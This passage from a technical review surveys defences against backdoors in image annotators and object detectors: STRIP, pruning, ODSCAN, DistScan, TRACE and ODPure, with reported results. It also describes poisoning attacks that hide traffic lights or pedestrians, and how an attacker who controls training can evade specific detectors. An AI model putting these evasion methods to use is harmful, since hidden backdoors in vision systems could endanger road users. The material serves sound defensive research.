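The defender measures this variation as entropy, −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p, where p is the probability of each class. If four classes each have a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits. If one class has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits, which suggests a trigger.

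Chen and colleagues tried STRIP on an ML-Decoder annotator with a backdoor that removes "traffic light". They blended 50 clean images with a photograph of a person, a car and a traffic light. If the blending had destroyed the trigger, the annotator should have reported the traffic light again. But the person and the car usually remained recognisable, so the backdoor stayed active. The missing label didn't stand out either, because fewer than 5% of MS-COCO images contain a traffic light. They tested only one photograph, but the same weakness would affect others.

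Zhang, Wang and colleagues adapted STRIP to detectors in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025). According to their supplementary material, they blended each image with 100 random noise patterns and averaged the entropy over all the boxes. They report AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen triggered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

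With YOLOv5 on MS-COCO, STRIP scored 0.73 against the generation attack from *BadDet* but 0.50 against the disappearance attack. The difference makes sense because the defender can measure the entropy of the box around an invented person, but the disappearance attack leaves no box to measure. Averaging entropy across boxes also weakens the signal when an image contains many normal ones.

### Seven defences against false labels

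Chen and colleagues considered five defences besides trigger reconstruction and STRIP. The table shows how all seven did against their label-only attack on MS-COCO.

| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | Search for a patch that activates the backdoor | Not run, since there is no patch |
| STRIP | Blend the image with clean ones | The missing traffic light did not stand out |
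| Saliency map | Highlight the pixels that influenced an answer | It highlighted the traffic light itself, or the car when the annotator invented a truck |
| Activation clustering | Split the model's internal responses to images with one label into two groups | The groups held 56% and 44% of the images, with no small suspicious group |
| Fine-tuning | Retrain on 5,000 clean images | ASR was still 65% |
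| Pruning | Remove the neurons that are least active on clean images | ASR rose and mAP fell |
| Input preprocessing | Transform the images, after retraining on 10,000 transformed clean ones | ASR fell from 90% to 38%, and mAP from 90 to 70 |

Some of these failures are less convincing than others. Chen and colleagues judged activation clustering by the sizes of the two groups, which doesn't show whether the falsified images had gathered in one of them. They suggest that pruning strengthened the backdoor because it removed some neurons that had learned from correctly labelled images to counteract it. But pruning also makes the annotator worse at recognising objects in general. Every missed traffic light counts as a success for a disappearance attack, so this damage could raise the ASR too.

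Fine-tuning on clean images is unlikely to change a model's response to a patch trigger much, because none of those images contain the patch. With a label-only attack, some clean images do contain the trigger, and their correct labels contradict the attacker's rule. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is why the ASR fell to 65%, and that there were too few such images to remove the backdoor. At the rate in their training set, about 75 of the 5,000 images would show a person, a car and a traffic light, compared with about 1,200 falsified images in the original training. Chen and colleagues also froze the part of the annotator that extracts image features, and retrained for only five passes through the data.

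The same reasoning makes the preprocessing result harder to interpret. The defender retrained the whole annotator on 10,000 images, of which about 150 would contain the trigger. The extra correct examples may have weakened the backdoor more than the transformations did. Retraining on the same images without transforming them would show how much each contributed, and whether the 20-point loss in mAP was avoidable.

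### Resetting part of the annotator

Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending against Clean-Image Backdoor Attack in Multi-Label Classification*, designed a defence specifically for label-only attacks. They observed that weights converge differently in backdoored and clean annotators. In their method, the owner resets some of the suspect model's weights to new initial values and fine-tunes it for a few iterations. To preserve accuracy, they use knowledge distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. The method needs no additional clean images, and they report that it worked on two benchmark datasets.

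*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) uses a similar combination of resetting and distillation and explains why it can work. A backdoored model normally behaves correctly on clean images, so a second model trained to match its outputs on those images learns the correct behaviour without the response to the trigger. In the paper's experiments, images with the trigger formed separate groups in the backdoored model's internal features. After distillation, they overlapped with clean images of their true class.

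That explanation doesn't fully apply to label-only attacks. An ordinary street photograph can contain the trigger, and the suspect annotator would then pass on its wrong answer about the traffic light. For the defence to work, resetting the weights has to remove the false rule, and the remaining training must not reintroduce it. Giving the copied answers less weight on images with common combinations of objects might help, but the owner would not know which combination the attacker chose.

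### Checking the labels instead of the model

The owner can look for the false labels directly. One option is double annotation, in which two independent contractors label the same images. The co-occurrence check described earlier needs no second labeller, but it requires a reliable estimate of how often the combination should occur.

Suppose the owner of 80,000 images has a second contractor relabel a random sample of 2,000. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, about 30 of these show a person, a car and a traffic light, and the first contractor, who is dishonest, has left out the traffic light every time. If an honest contractor misses one traffic light in five, the chance of 30 omissions in 30 images is about one in 10<sup>21</sup>. MS-COCO's 80 categories form 82,160 combinations of three, so the owner could test every combination and still have overwhelming evidence.

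The owner has to group the disagreements by the other labels in the image, because thirty disagreements spread over 2,000 images would otherwise look like normal carelessness.

All seven defences in Chen and colleagues' study rely on the suspect model. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) explains that this is a disadvantage against label-only attacks because the poisoned images are unchanged and closely resemble clean ones, so the suspect model provides little basis for separating them. The paper's method uses CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text, to help divide the training data into clean and poisoned parts. An owner could also use such a model as an inexpensive second annotator, to check whether each street photograph contains a traffic light. Like the two audits, that use still needs to be tested against a backdoored annotator.

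### Inspecting a detector before using it

Django (2023) and ODSCAN (2024) reconstruct triggers for detectors. According to Zhang and colleagues, both require access to the model's weights and training data. ODSCAN narrows its search by assuming that the trigger is a patch in one place and changes one particular class into another, such as a car into a person. It also assumes that the patch has a solid colour.

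These assumptions suit a plain sticker on a traffic sign, but not a trigger that affects everything in view. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* tested ODSCAN on 216 detectors with SPONGE, BLINDING or global misclassification backdoors, and ODSCAN classified all of them as clean. SPONGE has no particular target class, while BLINDING and global misclassification affect every class. A chessboard trigger also breaks the assumption of a solid colour. Running the search for 100 steps instead of 30 did not help.

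The researchers who ran the test were promoting a rival method, but their explanation follows from how ODSCAN works. In their tests on VOC, ODSCAN also did poorly against the generation, regional misclassification and disappearance attacks from *BadDet*, with an average AUROC of 0.58.

Module inconsistency analysis, from *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024), compares the two stages of a detector such as Faster R-CNN. A backdoor usually affects one stage more than the other, so their outputs may conflict. For example, the proposal network might mark a region as an object while the second stage labels it as background. The defender then resets the affected stage and retrains the detector on a small set of clean images. The paper reports a 90% improvement in backdoor removal over ordinary fine-tuning, with an accuracy loss below 4%.

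The method doesn't apply to one-stage detectors such as YOLOv5, and it can fail when a backdoor affects both stages. In the pre-NMS study's tests on Faster R-CNN, half of the detectors in each comparison had a backdoor, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The method's accuracy against BLINDING was 89% on VOC and 78% on MS-COCO, but its accuracy against SPONGE was only 50% on both datasets.

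Its AUROC against SPONGE was 0.00 because every backdoored detector had a lower inconsistency score than every clean one. The score therefore distinguished the two groups, but in the opposite direction from the one the test assumes. SPONGE raises the scores in both stages, which could make the stages agree more than usual. A test that also flagged unusually low inconsistency scores might therefore catch it.

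### Counting predictions before NMS

The same 2026 study proposes DistScan, which examines the boxes a detector considers before NMS. The defender runs the detector on clean images and compares each class's share of the predictions with its share of the objects in the training data. These shares should be similar if the detector has no backdoor. A backdoor that makes the detector label other objects as persons tends to raise the number of "person" predictions even without a trigger, and one that hides persons tends to lower it.

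DistScan measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

Here P and Q are the two sets of proportions, M is their average, and KL(P, M) is Σ P log<sub>2</sub>(P/M), summed over the classes. The divergence is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if they have no class in common. If the training objects are 60% people, 30% cars and 10% traffic lights, and the detector's predictions are 80%, 15% and 5%, the divergence is about 0.035. The defender flags the detector if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

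DistScan correctly classified 92% to 100% of detectors in each setting across SPONGE, BLINDING and global misclassification, with an average of 97%. Its average AUROC was 0.87 for the other three attacks from *BadDet* and some additional detectors.

The test conditions favoured DistScan. The researchers kept only backdoored detectors whose mAP fell below 5 on triggered images, which excluded weaker backdoors. In the main results, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the detectors they were testing. In an appendix, they set the threshold from clean detectors alone, which is closer to what an owner could do.

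The method is sensitive to its settings. It ignores predictions with a confidence below 0.0005. Raising this cut-off to 0.001 reduced its accuracy with Faster R-CNN on MS-COCO from 95% to 68%. Using whole images instead of cropped objects reduced the accuracy to 69%.

DistScan also needs accurate class counts for the training data, and the owner may have to get these from the supplier who planted the backdoor. That supplier could publish counts that match the backdoored detector's predictions. The owner would be safer with counts from a public dataset or a trusted sample, provided the supplier trained on similar data.

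### Testing each image as it arrives

Chan and colleagues proposed the Detector Cleanse defence together with their attacks in *BadDet*. It works like STRIP but blends features from clean objects into each predicted box. In Zhang and colleagues' reimplementation, the defender uses 100 of these features and flags an image if the average entropy falls outside a range calculated from clean images. Its average AUROC on MS-COCO was between 0.63 and 0.66 for three detectors. Zhang and colleagues object that it needs different criteria for different attacks, which a defender would have to know in advance.

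The TRACE defence needs only the detector's final output and some publicly available images. It uses separate tests for invented and hidden objects because only the invented ones appear in that output.

To find a false object created by a trigger, TRACE blends the image with different backgrounds and measures how much the confidence of each box varies. An ordinary detector uses context, so its confidence in a car may fall if the road begins to look like a forest. Confidence in a false person depends much less on the scene, and in one example its variance across 50 backgrounds was only 0.008. Confidence in stop signs is also unusually stable because they all look alike, so TRACE compares stable objects with reference pictures and ignores close matches.

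To find a hidden object, TRACE pastes a small picture of a stop sign at many positions in the image. The detector recognises the sign almost everywhere on a clean image, but if the image contains a disappearance trigger, its confidence in the sign drops near the trigger and recovers when the sign covers the trigger completely. Covering the trigger can also make the hidden object reappear. Large changes of either kind suggest a backdoor.

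TRACE combines the two measurements into one score:

σ(variation as the stop sign moves) − σ(variation as the background changes)

As before, σ converts each value to a number between 0 and 1. A high score means that the image reacts strongly to the stop sign, has an unusually stable object, or both.

| Attack, YOLOv5 on MS-COCO | TRACE, AUROC | Detector Cleanse, AUROC | STRIP, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
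| Generation | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Disappearance | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Regional misclassification | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Global misclassification | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Label-only disappearance | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

TRACE outperformed the other two methods in every row. It was weakest against the label-only attack, adapted here to a detector. In the supplementary material, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the trigger, which consists of ordinary objects that are harder to distinguish from the rest of the scene. SCALE-UP, a classifier defence that brightens pixels and checks whether predictions stay the same, scored 0.37 against this attack and tended to rate the triggered images as less suspicious than the clean ones.

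TRACE would be hard to use on live video. Its recommended settings use 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of stop signs, which adds about 80 runs of the detector per image. False alarms are another problem, since even a 1% rate would produce 18 a minute on a camera that records 30 frames a second.

### Cleaning the image or repairing the detector

Flagging a suspicious image doesn't tell a car what is in front of it. *ODPure* therefore tries to remove the trigger's effect and recover the correct boxes. It has three steps:

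- It makes 45 altered versions of the image, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths.
- It restores each version with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which fills in lost detail.
- It runs the detector on all the restored versions and groups similar boxes. It keeps a box if at least ten predictions agree, using the most confident one.

A real car should appear in many versions, while a false object should appear only where the trigger survived.

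| Attack on MS-COCO | YOLOv5, ASR before | YOLOv5, ASR after | Faster R-CNN, ASR before | Faster R-CNN, ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 99.8% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Misclassification | 94.6% | 1.5% | 91.9% | 16.3% |
| Disappearance | 99.9% | 25.4% | 81.7% | 28.0% |

mAP after the defence stayed within 3 points of its clean value. ZIP, a similar defence built for classifiers, cut the ASR of the misclassification attack on YOLOv5 to 2.8% but left an mAP of only 30.6, compared with 52.0 for *ODPure*. A classifier may still recognise a blurred car, but a detector also needs sharp edges to place its box.

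Restoration matters especially for disappearance attacks. Without it, the attack success rate on MS-COCO was still 94.5%, probably in part because the detector also missed objects in the damaged images. A single blur followed by restoration lowered the rate to 30.0%, close to the full method's 25.4%. The gap was larger on VOC, where the rates were 37.4% and 20.8%. The full method takes about 15 seconds per image on an RTX 3090, so it is better suited to offline safety checks than to use in a moving car.

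An owner with access to the weights can try to repair the detector itself. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on clean data equal to 2–4% of the training set, but the BadDet+ attack still largely worked. On their traffic-sign dataset, 2% is only about 50 images. A larger clean set might do more, but clean images contain no triggers, so they don't directly correct how the detector responds to them. Module inconsistency analysis is meant to address this by resetting weights before retraining, but it first has to find the affected stage.

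### Access, coverage and scene-wide attacks

The table compares the defences for detectors. The results use different measures, so they do not rank the methods.

| Defence | Access needed | Attacks tested | Detectors tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django and ODSCAN | Weights and training data | For ODSCAN: scene-wide attacks and the other *BadDet* attacks | For ODSCAN: YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and others | ODSCAN: 50% accuracy on scene-wide attacks, AUROC 0.58 on the others |
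| Module inconsistency analysis | Outputs of both stages; weights and clean images for repair | SPONGE, BLINDING, global misclassification | Faster R-CNN | 50–89% accuracy |
| DistScan | Predictions before NMS, clean images, class counts | The same three, plus the other *BadDet* attacks | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8, DETR | 92–100% accuracy on scene-wide attacks, AUROC 0.87 on the additional tests |
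| Detector Cleanse | Final output, clean object features, knowledge of the attack | Seven attacks, including BLINDING and label-only | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN, DETR | Average AUROC 0.63–0.66 on MS-COCO |
| TRACE | Final output, public images | The same seven | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN, DETR | Average AUROC 0.82–0.90 on MS-COCO |
| *ODPure* | Final output, a pretrained restoration model | Generation, misclassification, disappearance | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN | ASR reduced to 0–28% |
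| Fine-tuning | Weights, clean images | BadDet+, AnywhereDoor, SPONGE and BLINDING | Include YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | The backdoors largely survived |

ODSCAN fails on all three scene-wide attacks and module inconsistency analysis fails on SPONGE, but DistScan worked against all three. TRACE scored 0.97 against BLINDING with YOLOv5 on MS-COCO, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it against SPONGE. ODPure has no results for either SPONGE or BLINDING.

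### When the attacker knows the defence

Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE against an attacker who controls training and knows exactly how TRACE works. During training, the attacker penalises the detector whenever the new backgrounds or the moving stop sign affect its output differently on triggered images than on clean ones. Increasing the weight of this penalty makes the backdoor harder to detect but less effective.

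| Weight of the penalty | Generation, AUROC / ASR | Disappearance, AUROC / ASR | Regional misclassification, AUROC / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.94 / 98% | 0.85 / 89% | 0.93 / 95% |
| 0.00005 | 0.88 / 94% | 0.79 / 84% | 0.89 / 93% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75 / 84% | 0.58 / 75% | 0.70 / 81% |
| 0.0005 | 0.62 / 73% | 0.59 / 58% | 0.61 / 68% |

With a weight of 0.0001, the disappearance attack still hid objects 75% of the time, while TRACE did little better than guessing. The TRACE paper calls these attacks a failure because the attacker has to give up some success to avoid detection. That is too generous to TRACE, since an attacker who needs to hide one pedestrian may well accept those odds.

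*ODPure* tested its defence against triggers chosen because they might survive cleaning. With a Poké Ball sticker, which the restoration model might mistake for a real object, the ASR after cleaning rose to between 7% and 46%. A plain white square was harder to remove, since blur and noise do little to a pattern without texture. On MS-COCO with YOLOv5, the ASR after cleaning was 57.0% for generation attacks, 62.3% for misclassification attacks and 56.4% for disappearance attacks.

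*ODPure* reports in its main text that it reduces the white square's attack success rate by over 60%, but the largest reduction in its published results is about 56%, from 86.6% to 38.5%. The white square was also smaller than the chessboard used in the standard misclassification and disappearance tests, at 15 pixels wide compared with 29. A larger white square might survive the defence even more often.

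These attackers changed only the trigger's appearance. Someone who controls training could also train the detector on triggered images that *ODPure* has already damaged and restored, so that the backdoor responds to whatever remains of the trigger. DistScan's main experiments include no attacker who tries to evade it. Such an attacker could add a training penalty that keeps the detector's class proportions on clean images close to those in the training data. Testing that attack would show how much of DistScan's accuracy depends on attackers not trying to evade it.
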